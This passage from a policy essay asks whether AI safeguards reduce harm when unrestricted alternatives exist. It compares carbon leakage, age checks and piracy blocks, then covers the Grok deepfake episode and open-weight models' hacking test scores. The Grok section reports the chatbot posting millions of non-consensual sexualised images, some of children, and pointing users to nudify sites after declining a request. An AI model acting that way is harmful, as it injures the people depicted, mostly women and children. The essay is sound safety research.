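Turkey responded to this incentive before the levy began. In 2021 its deputy environment minister called the levy "a very big threat" because 48% of Turkish exports went to the EU, and said Turkey would introduce a carbon price to avoid it (Wolfram and Clausing, 2023). In November 2026 the Commission set detailed rules for deductions, which explicitly include Turkey's emissions trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*).

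Other countries seem to have responded too. *Carbon pricing beyond borders* (2026), a Bruegel working paper, covers 163 countries from 2014 to 2025. Countries that sold more of the affected goods to the EU became more likely to announce carbon pricing after the Commission previewed the levy in 2019. On average, an extra percentage point of exposure raised the probability of adoption by about 2%. The effect was concentrated in high- and upper-middle-income countries. Bruegel's *The European Union is exporting carbon pricing through trade* (2026) suggests that poorer governments lack the money and administrative capacity to follow.

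A copied carbon price may also be much lower than the original. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 carbon pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of the world's emissions at an average of nearly $21 a tonne. In PIK's model, which uses a price of $100, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would join the EU, and the global cut would reach 691 million tonnes. China would join only if the price were below $20. So the levy turns some leakage into diffusion, but it gives the least incentive to China, whose participation would make a large difference.

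### Steel mills and model files

Most of the barriers that kept factories in Europe don't exist in AI. A steelmaker that wants to leave has to build a new mill, and a foreign rival needs spare capacity to take its customers. One published model can serve any number of people, and copying the file costs almost nothing, although the largest models still need substantial computing power to run. The closest comparisons are the easily moved industries that did invest elsewhere and the French manufacturers that changed suppliers without moving.

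Quality differences matter more in AI than in heavy industry. Foreign steel does much the same job as European steel, while an unrestricted model may do a harmful task badly. Leakage in heavy industry stayed low mainly because little production moved (a low *s*). If leakage stays low in AI, the more likely reason is that the alternative is worse (a low *r*). A steelworks remains expensive to move, but the protection in AI shrinks each time someone publishes a better open-weight model.

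The French data also give reason for caution about early results, because significant leakage appeared only eight years after the scheme began. Even if few people switch models in the months after a new safeguard, more may switch later as restrictions tighten and alternatives become better known.

Free allowances reduced carbon costs for the companies most likely to move abroad. AI companies can similarly offer tiered access to verified security testers, which would give them less reason to switch to other models. Tiered access need not weaken safeguards against abusers if the verification works, whereas free allowances weakened the carbon price for the polluters it was meant to restrain.

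A border levy would be much harder to imitate for AI, because nobody inspects downloads the way customs officers can inspect steel, and a free file may have no seller to charge. Governments could set safety conditions for foreign AI services that want business customers, and for cloud companies that host open-weight models. They could also accept equivalent safeguards required by other countries, much as the EU credits foreign carbon prices. But these conditions, like the AI Act, would not reach people who run modified copies at home.

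## Age checks and piracy blocks, and how many users switched

Someone who faces an age check on a pornography site, or finds a piracy site blocked, can usually open a free foreign alternative within seconds. Switching AI models is more like this than like moving a factory. Researchers have measured how people responded to both age checks and piracy blocks.

### American age checks

In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is pornographic. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check law 6–3 in June 2025. Twenty-five states had such laws in force by January 2026, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026).

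The two largest pornography sites in the United States responded differently to state age-check laws. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana, but in nearly every other state with a law it blocked all visitors rather than use the more intrusive checks those states required. XVideos, based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used this difference to study where Pornhub's users went.

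Lang and colleagues had to estimate how many searches there would have been in each state without its law. They used synthetic control, which combines data from states without such a law to match the state's searches before its law began. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Their version of the method can handle many states whose laws began at different times. They published their hypotheses and code in advance, then repeated the analysis with other plausible choices, and the results were similar.

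In the three months after an age-check law took effect, Google searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for "VPN" rose by 23.6% and searches for "porn" by 4.3%. A VPN, or virtual private network, routes a user's traffic through another place, so a Texan can appear to be in California.

These figures measure Google searches, which are an imperfect guide to the number of users. Google reports each search term on its own scale, where 100 is the term's busiest week, so a point for Pornhub may represent many more searches than a point for XVideos. The figures also count repeat searches by the same person and miss people who type in the address directly. VPN users may appear to be searching from another state, so some of the people Pornhub seems to have lost may still be using it. Lang and colleagues found that searches correlated strongly with estimated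 visits, at 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. The direction of the change is therefore fairly secure, but the number of people who switched is unknown.

A rough range for *s*, the substitution rate, can still be estimated. If both sites drew the same number of searches before the laws, XVideos gained about 94 searches for every 100 that Pornhub lost. If XVideos drew half as many, it gained about 47. Both figures leave out people who moved to smaller sites or used a VPN.

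The switch to XVideos also weakened with time. In the first month, XVideos gained 137 points while Pornhub lost 139.7, so the gain was 98% of the loss. Over three months, it was 82%. Some people may have lost interest in XVideos or found other sites they preferred.

In the published version of the study, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), Lang and colleagues judge that total consumption probably fell. The evidence is indirect, and searches for "porn" went up, though people may only have been looking for a new site.

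Another objection is that Google's data don't show anyone's age. Many of the people Pornhub turned away were adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop, and adults who dislike uploading an identity card have good reason to go elsewhere. Children may switch more or less often than adults do. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, argues that minors are especially adept at using VPNs, which would make the laws more of an obstacle to adults than to children.

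### British age checks

The UK began enforcing age checks on pornography sites on 25 July 2025, under its Online Safety Act. Visitors typically have to show photo identification or let software estimate their age from their face.

Visits to the large sites fell at once. *UK porn traffic down since beginning of age checks* cites figures from the regulator, Ofcom, showing that Pornhub had 7.2 million monthly visitors from the UK later that year, 36% fewer than in August 2024. XVideos was down 27% and Chaturbate 18%. Daily VPN users rose from 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell back to 900,000. Pornhub alone had lost about four million monthly visitors, so VPNs probably explain only part of the fall, although daily and monthly figures are only roughly comparable.

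XVideos, which ignored the American states' age-check laws, does check ages in Britain, so moving there from Pornhub no longer avoids a check. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that by June 2026 all ten of the most popular pornography sites had checks, as did 64 of the top 100, up from 41 the previous August. Another ten blocked British visitors, and the other 26 were open to anyone.

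Ofcom estimates that people in the UK visit about 20,000 pornography sites, and the smaller ones are much less likely to check ages. Among roughly the 200 most popular sites, about 90% of the most visited had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the least visited. Many sites that introduced checks saw a sharp drop in visitors, while some sites without checks gained visitors. Ofcom concludes that checks work on individual sites but "not yet at an overall system level".

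A site that adds checks loses visitors and advertising revenue, which Ofcom thinks may discourage other sites from adding them. Fines are meant to counter that incentive. In July 2026, the regulator fined one operator for failing to comply, as McGrady (2026) reports in *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*. When Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £730,000 in September, it also announced that the provider's site was deploying checks. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's checks comply. But fining providers one at a time is slow because there are 20,000 sites.

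### What British children did

Ofcom's *Children’s Passive Online Measurement* (2026) comes closer to counting people. With permission from the children and their parents, researchers put tracking software on the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14. They recorded each child's browsing for 28 days, between October 2025 and March 2026.

In that time, 54 of the 701 children, or 8%, opened a pornography site. About 7% of all the children opened at least one site with an age check, and 4%, or half of the 54, opened only sites with checks. So about 3% opened both kinds, which puts *s* at roughly 3 ÷ 7, or 43%, for children of this age.

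The estimate is uncertain because it rests on a few dozen children and on rounded percentages. A child may have opened the unchecked site first, or opened either site by accident, since any visit of a second or more counted. The data also omit children who encountered an age check in the summer and gave up, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be higher, because turning on a VPN on an iPhone switched off the tracking software. In a separate Ofcom survey, 5% of children said they had used a VPN in the past six months to access something age-restricted, but children may be reluctant to admit this.

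The browsing records also show how much effort switching took. Almost two thirds of visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that children were trying one site after another until they found one they could enter. Most of the 54 children had used a search engine just before at least one visit. Ofcom had also tracked one 14-year-old boy before the checks began, when he used only Pornhub. After they began, he tried 25 sites in a month and spent nearly half his time on one that had no check.

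A tenth of the children who opened a pornography site accounted for 78% of the time the group spent on such sites. Ofcom left one child out of its totals because that child's 1,441 visits to seven sites without age checks would have distorted the averages. *s* is therefore higher if it measures time spent rather than the number of children.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, wants search engines to make sites without age checks harder for children to find, according to AVN's *Ofcom Releases Annual Report on AV Usage, TikTok Probed* (2026). EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports that the share of children who encountered harmful material online hardly changed in the first nine months. That share also covers bullying, violence and other material, so it can't show whether the checks reduced exposure to pornography.

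### British piracy blocks

From 2011, British courts ordered internet providers to block certain film piracy sites. The pirated films stayed online, and users could still find them through other sites, copies of the blocked sites at new addresses, or a VPN.

Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied three rounds of blocks. The providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the most popular piracy site in the country, in May 2012, 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014. The researchers used browsing data from a company's tracking panel, which included 24,620 people for the 2014 round. Everyone faced the same blocks, so the researchers compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little. Any change in behaviour caused by the blocks should be largest among the heavy users.

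The table shows average monthly visits per person among the heaviest users of the blocked sites, in the three months before and after each round of blocking. The last column shows the estimated effect on paid streaming for everyone who had used the blocked sites.

| Round | Sites blocked | Visits to blocked sites | Visits to other piracy sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
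| 2012 | 1 | 231 → 12 | 96 → 115 | No lasting increase |
| 2013 | 19 | 52 → 5 | 15 → 9 | +8% |
| 2014 | 53 | 85 → 16 | 179 → 62 | +7% to +12% |

When only The Pirate Bay was blocked, its users visited other piracy sites more often and used VPNs more. When many sites were blocked together, some users turned to services like Netflix. In 2014 the blocks also made people without a subscription 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to take one out.

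Visit counts give a surprisingly low *s* for 2012. The heaviest users made about 220 fewer visits to The Pirate Bay and 19 more to other piracy sites, so the alternatives replaced only 9% of the lost visits. Piracy was falling generally that summer, and the study's regression implies that other torrent sites, where users download files from one another, gained about 41 visits relative to that trend, which would replace only 19% of the lost visits.

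But visits don't measure how many films people downloaded. Someone who checked The Pirate Bay several times a day out of habit may have downloaded just as many films elsewhere in fewer visits. That would fit the lack of a lasting rise in paid streaming, though some people may have just watched less. Judging by the lost visits, *s* is perhaps a fifth, but the streaming figures don't rule out a value near 1.

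For 2014, visits to other piracy sites also fell, so the same calculation shows no switching. This result probably exaggerates the effect of the blocks. Visits to those other sites were already declining slightly faster among heavy users before the blocks, and Danaher and colleagues don't quantify the extra fall. People selected for unusually heavy use in one period also tend to use less in the next, even without blocks.

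The number of sites blocked may not fully explain the difference between 2012 and the later rounds. Netflix arrived in Britain in January 2012, so pirates had better legal options by 2013. The study also followed people for only three months after each round, which may be too short for them to find and learn to trust new piracy sites. The film industry helps to fund the research centre behind the study, but Danaher told TorrentFreak, in *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, that the centre guarantees his right to publish regardless of what the film studios think of the results.

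### Why partial coverage can achieve so little

Danaher and colleagues attribute their results to the time and effort it takes to find another site and learn to use it. When only one site is blocked, most of its users already know another, but blocking 53 leaves many users searching among unfamiliar sites, some of which carry malicious software, and makes a paid service more attractive.

Their 2013 data also suggest that the larger rounds of blocking didn't simply frighten people. Some of the sites blocked that year listed links to films on cyberlockers, which are file-storage services. Fear of prosecution should have reduced visits to both cyberlockers and the remaining torrent sites, which those lists didn't link to, but only visits to cyberlockers fell.

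The last few blocks can matter most, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten other sites offer the same films, each user has a 30% chance of knowing any one of them, and users switch if they know at least one that still works. With all ten open, 97% of users switch. Blocking five reduces this only to 83%, but blocking four more reduces it to 30%. Real users can also search for sites they don't know, so the true figures would be higher and would depend heavily on what search engines show.

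Earlier studies that Danaher and colleagues review fit this pattern. Dutch providers' block on The Pirate Bay produced no lasting fall in piracy. When the German authorities closed Kino.to, a popular list of links, new lists replaced it. Closing Megaupload was more effective because it removed a huge store of the films themselves and broke links to them on other sites. It raised digital revenue from Hollywood films by 6.5% to 8.5%. In an experiment, moving pirate links down the search results also led people to watch more films legally.

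An AI company that refuses requests that equally good, well-known rivals accept is in much the same position as Pornhub in Texas. Many of its users will leave, including legitimate ones who dislike identity checks. If every well-known service refused, a casual abuser would have to find an obscure one or learn to run a model, and might give up. The last popular service to adopt a safeguard could therefore make more difference than the first. But an abuser as persistent as the boy who tried 25 sites would probably still find an alternative.

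Open-weight models make wide coverage harder to maintain, because blocking a website by court order doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Search engines could still make new copies harder to find.

XVideos offers much the same content as Pornhub, and a pirated film is the same on any site, so *r*, the relative effectiveness of the alternative, is close to 1 in both cases. If an unrestricted AI model is worse than the safeguarded one, the same rate of switching would undo less of the safeguard's effect.

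## Sexual deepfakes and the Grok episode

Sexual deepfakes are AI-generated images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual situation, usually without their consent. Unrestricted tools for making them are older than ChatGPT, and by late 2025 anyone could make one on a website for less than a dollar. Then users of Elon Musk's social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs to undress the people in them, and within two weeks it had posted millions of sexualised images. This suggests that safeguards can matter even where unrestricted alternatives exist, since otherwise one more product with weak safeguards should have made little difference.

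### From face swaps to nudify websites

In 2017, members of a Reddit forum called r/deepfakes put celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018, when it had more than 90,000 subscribers, and many of them moved to a site called MrDeepFakes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces how the tools developed from there. The early programs took skill to run and often gave poor results, but DeepNude, an app that altered photographs of women to make them appear nude, still gained more than 95,000 active users.

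Open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion made sexual deepfakes realistic. People have since retrained these models into tens of thousands of variants for making sexual images, mostly of women. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants, each built to reproduce the likeness of a particular real person.

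"Nudify" websites and apps, which typically run on such models, require no skill. The user uploads a photograph and gets back a nude. The first few images are usually free, and more cost about 10 to 50 cents each. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, found 181 websites that together averaged 40.1 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That figure overstates the number of abusers, because the list includes face-swap and photo-editing sites that lack safeguards, and some people probably visited several sites.

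### Which tools abusers choose

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, also monitors the forums where offenders discuss their methods. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as these offenders' "tool of choice" because the models run privately and without moderation. Some dark-web forums ban members who try to use commercial services such as Grok, since the providers could keep records that identify them.

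Refusals by closed models don't stop these offenders, who never ask those models for the images. But the risk of being traced keeps them on open models, which the foundation says are several months behind commercial ones. Closed models still help some offenders indirectly. The foundation's analysts found some who had hidden their purpose and asked mainstream chatbots for technical help setting up open models.

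The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open video models became much more widely available in 2025, and that the count depends on where its analysts look and what the public reports. If open models did cause most of the increase, then the refusals of commercial video generators had probably delayed this material until offenders had an alternative.

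Abusers who target adults are less cautious. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) analysed 282,154 posts about sexual deepfakes on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Three quarters of the requests for resources were for tools that people could run themselves. But Grok accounted for 12.9% of the mentions of particular models, slightly more than Stable Diffusion at 11.7%. Many people on 4chan don't make the images themselves. They post a photograph of a woman and ask someone else to do it, and 9,780 of the posts were from people seeking content this way. So some people would rather wait for a stranger's help than learn to use an open model, even on a forum full of advice about them.

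### Two weeks on X

Musk's company xAI owns X and makes Grok. In August 2025 it introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's website. X users could also tag Grok in a reply to someone's photograph and ask it to edit the picture, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread. During December, more and more users asked it to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes.

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine days.

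Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual: the European nonprofit AI Forensics, in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026); Conger and colleagues at the New York Times; and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit.

| Who estimated | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 | People in "minimal attire" | 53% | None given |
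| Conger and colleagues | 31 Dec–8 Jan | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images and used AI to help classify them. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised, and the center applied that share to the 4.6 million images Grok made in those 11 days. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 in total. Sampling error could shift the 65% figure by less than one percentage point and the estimate for children by about a fifth in either direction.

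The center's definition introduces more uncertainty than its sampling. The center counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, didn't say how many of the people pictured had consented. Many probably hadn't, since AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post. All three estimates leave out images that people made privately in Grok's own app.

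### What xAI changed, and what happened next

X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, on 8 or 9 January. Subscribers' share of the images then rose from 22% to virtually all. On 14 January the company announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that this restriction applied to subscribers too.

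AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Conger and colleagues wrote a week later that Grok was largely ignoring requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November and the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most date from the two weeks up to 11 January, but people still posted over 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, even though Grok seemed to have stopped complying by then. The search must have missed most requests, because Grok made millions of images, so the trend is more useful than the totals. The share of harmful attempts that the safeguard stops, *b*, therefore appears to have risen from very low to fairly high within two weeks on X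 itself.

The January restrictions on Grok on X didn't cover Grok's own app or website, which were the nearest alternatives. AI Forensics found that on 20 January people could still use Grok outside X to make sexualised images of individuals. Filters there seem to have improved later. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* cites researchers who told WIRED that Grok now undresses fewer real people, though users still got explicit videos by describing them indirectly. According to the article, people on Reddit and deepfake forums have complained about the tighter moderation. Deepfake forum members presumably know where to find other tools, so their complaints suggest that they had found Grok better or more convenient.

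### Whether Grok's users would have gone elsewhere

If everyone who wanted these images already had an equally good tool, Grok would only have drawn users away from nudify sites, and the total number of images would have stayed the same. Nobody measured that total. A fall in visits to nudify sites during the surge and a rise after X's restrictions would suggest that users had switched to Grok and back, but the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's traffic figure is an average for December to March, so it can't show either change.

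The size of the surge also doesn't show whether people would have made these images without Grok. Conger and colleagues compare it with MrDeepFakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. This comparison may overstate how exceptional Grok was, because nudify sites produce images privately and nobody counts them. If a fifth of those sites' 40.1 million monthly visitors each made one image a month, they would make about 270,000 images a day, roughly the rate the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated for Grok. It is therefore at least arithmetically possible that Grok's users would otherwise have made their images elsewhere.

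It is unlikely, though, given what they asked for. Most of the pictures Grok posted on X were much less explicit than those from nudify sites, so people who already used such sites had little reason to switch to Grok for private use. But Grok posted its pictures publicly, as replies beneath the woman's own photograph. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified public humiliation as a common motive for making sexual deepfakes. Someone with that motive can get a more explicit picture from a nudify site, but then has to post it and hope that the victim sees it. The relative effectiveness of the alternative, *r*, was therefore well below 1 for public harassment, though it may have been above 1 for private use.

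Publicity makes it hard to isolate the effect of Grok's weak safeguards. They were already weak in early December, but the number of images multiplied only after Musk's post. Ding and colleagues cite a WIRED investigation which found that people had also used ChatGPT and Gemini to strip women in photographs down to bikinis, yet neither product had a comparable public surge. The jump on 31 December therefore shows how much abuse publicity can bring to a product that doesn't refuse such requests, but it is less informative about the effect of weak safeguards without publicity. Still, the publicity would have produced far fewer images if Grok had refused the requests.

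Some of the demand surely came from people who joined in because everyone else was doing it, and many of them would have lost interest by February whatever xAI did. Fading novelty could explain much of the fall in requests, but it is a poor explanation for the fall in the *share* of images showing people in minimal attire, or for the tens of thousands of later requests that Grok seems not to have answered. Besides, few of these casual abusers would go looking for a nudify site.

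Price probably mattered less than it seems. Non-subscribers made 78% of the images before X restricted the feature to subscribers and almost none afterwards, and Conger and colleagues say the restriction significantly reduced the total. But nudify sites also give away a few images and charge only cents for the rest. Subscribing to X takes effort as well as money, and it attaches payment details to the account, which may deter someone about to harass a stranger. The restriction's separate effect is also impossible to measure, because it came days after Musk warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences, and just as the novelty was wearing off.

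The substitution rate, *s*, was therefore probably well below 1 for the people who joined in on X, though the data aren't sufficient to calculate it. Safeguards can matter even when *s* isn't very low. If people would have made half of the 1.8 million images reported by Conger and colleagues with other tools, Grok's weak safeguards would still have added 900,000 images of women in nine days, all of which Grok posted publicly.

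*(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Patane's report for the research company Graphika, describes X users who asked Grok which app was best for undressing women. Grok named specific services and linked to them. Patane couldn't tell whether these users wanted the tools or were advertising them. Either way, a chatbot raises *s* by itself when it declines to make an image and then recommends a website that will.

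### Laws against the images and the tools

Governments reacted to Grok within days. According to AI Forensics' timeline, France opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and Britain and California opened investigations that week. xAI tightened its safeguards under this pressure. Governments can't easily put the same pressure on nudify sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue managed to identify 14 companies behind the sites it studied, registered in places as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles. None was registered in a single country with transparent ownership.

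American federal law deals with the images rather than the tools used to make them. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. According to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*, it also gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a procedure for removing such images. San Francisco's city attorney has sued the operators of 22 of the tools (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). The British government promised in December 2025 to make supplying such tools a crime.

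EU lawmakers agreed to ban AI "nudifier" apps in May 2026, after what Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) calls "global outrage" over Grok. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), companies may no longer sell or offer AI systems in the EU for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, or systems that lack reasonable safety measures to prevent people from making them. The rules also cover those who deploy such systems.

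The ban's requirement for reasonable safety measures may be its most useful part, because it reaches mainstream products like Grok, whose developers can't excuse missing safeguards by pointing out that nudify sites exist. The ban will probably do less about those sites, since many of their operators hide their identity, or about image models people have already downloaded. It is too new for anyone to have measured its effect.

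### Cutting nudify sites off from app stores, advertising and payments

Governments and campaigners have also pressed the companies that nudify services depend on. In January 2026, the Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2026) listed 55 nudify apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's. Google removed 31 and Apple 25, according to Android Authority. A few months later, Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* identified more, and Apple removed another 15 and Google another seven. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find such apps easily in March, but by June the same searches no longer turned them up. This is progress in making the apps harder to find, but the counts don't show whether fewer people used nudify tools, since the websites stayed open.

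Traffic to the websites had held up under earlier pressure. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, found that legal action and moderation had closed some sites while the rest adapted. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* tracked ten of the largest, which together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Visits to one of the best known had more than doubled. These figures don't show the fall that campaigners wanted, though traffic might have grown faster without the pressure. As with the first British piracy block, users who lost one site could easily find another.

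Payment companies also have limited leverage. Many sites display familiar card logos, but when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced payments on 28 of them, it found card options that ran through cryptocurrency intermediaries. This makes it harder for card companies to identify these merchants and cut them off. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram's in-app currency.

Advertising bans face a similar problem. Indicator found more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools on Meta's platforms in 2025, despite Meta's commitment to stop them. According to Patane, the advertisers replaced explicit wording with hints and showed automated checkers a harmless page. Even a perfectly enforced ban might not achieve much, because display advertising accounted for only 2.7% of visits to the ten most popular sites from December 2025 to February 2026, though some people who now go there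 directly may have first heard of them through an advertisement. Unpaid search results brought in 25% of visits, so search engines could probably do more than advertising platforms to keep casual users away.

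## How far GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 trail the closed models

A nudify site can serve its customers almost as well with an adequate image model as with the best one. Breaking into a company's network is much harder, and a modest difference in a model's ability can decide whether the attack succeeds. Government testers have measured how far two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (released in June 2026) and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (released a month later), trail the closed models. The results help estimate *r*, the effectiveness of an unrestricted alternative relative to the safeguarded model.

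### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It combines many tests into a single score for each model. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted the time since the last date on which the best closed model of the time was not clearly better.

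Every score is an estimate, so Epoch recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results. It counted a closed model as "clearly better" if that model beat the open one in more than 95% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's own score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap was six months.

For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But both scores could be off by several points, and the two models may count as equal under the more lenient rule.

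The average score gap was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those more than eight months apart, so four months may understate how far the open models trail. Epoch gives two other reasons why it might. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with unpublished questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. Closed developers also sometimes withhold their best models, which leaves those models out of the comparison.

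Other estimates cover only hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by Lyptus Research, which rates models by how long their tasks would take a human. The table includes two more findings from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

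| Estimate | What the tests covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Many abilities, 2023–2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many abilities, January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | A long network attack (GLM-5.2) | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
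| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The tests differ, so these figures don't show that the gap widened during 2026. AISI's own measurements suggest it narrowed, because open-weight models released from January to September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in hacking.

All the estimates also measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, so they don't predict how long open models will take to match today's closed ones. AISI made this point about two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. An open model could be four months behind the closed models of February and still be far behind those of April.

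### GLM-5.2 on easy and hard tests

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

This was less flattering than some early accounts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at carrying out tasks by itself. CAISI's results, in percent, show that this depends heavily on the task:

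| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 relative to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 96% |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 | 84% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 56% |
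| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 52% |
| Building attacks on browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 | 37% |

The models score almost the same in mathematics because the test is too easy for all of them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that each benchmark suits models of a particular era, so comparing all models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake.

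GLM-5.2 reached 84% of the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but only 52% of the best score on PortBench, a private one that CAISI wrote. This fits Epoch's suspicion about tuning to public tests, though PortBench also seems to be harder. A faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gap, because CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the set-up.

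AISI found a similar pattern within hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring a decade of experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

AISI also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly less computing effort than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model of its time.

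### Kimi K3 and the last steps of an attack

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together and found that it was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had scored 21.4% in CAISI's earlier report. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

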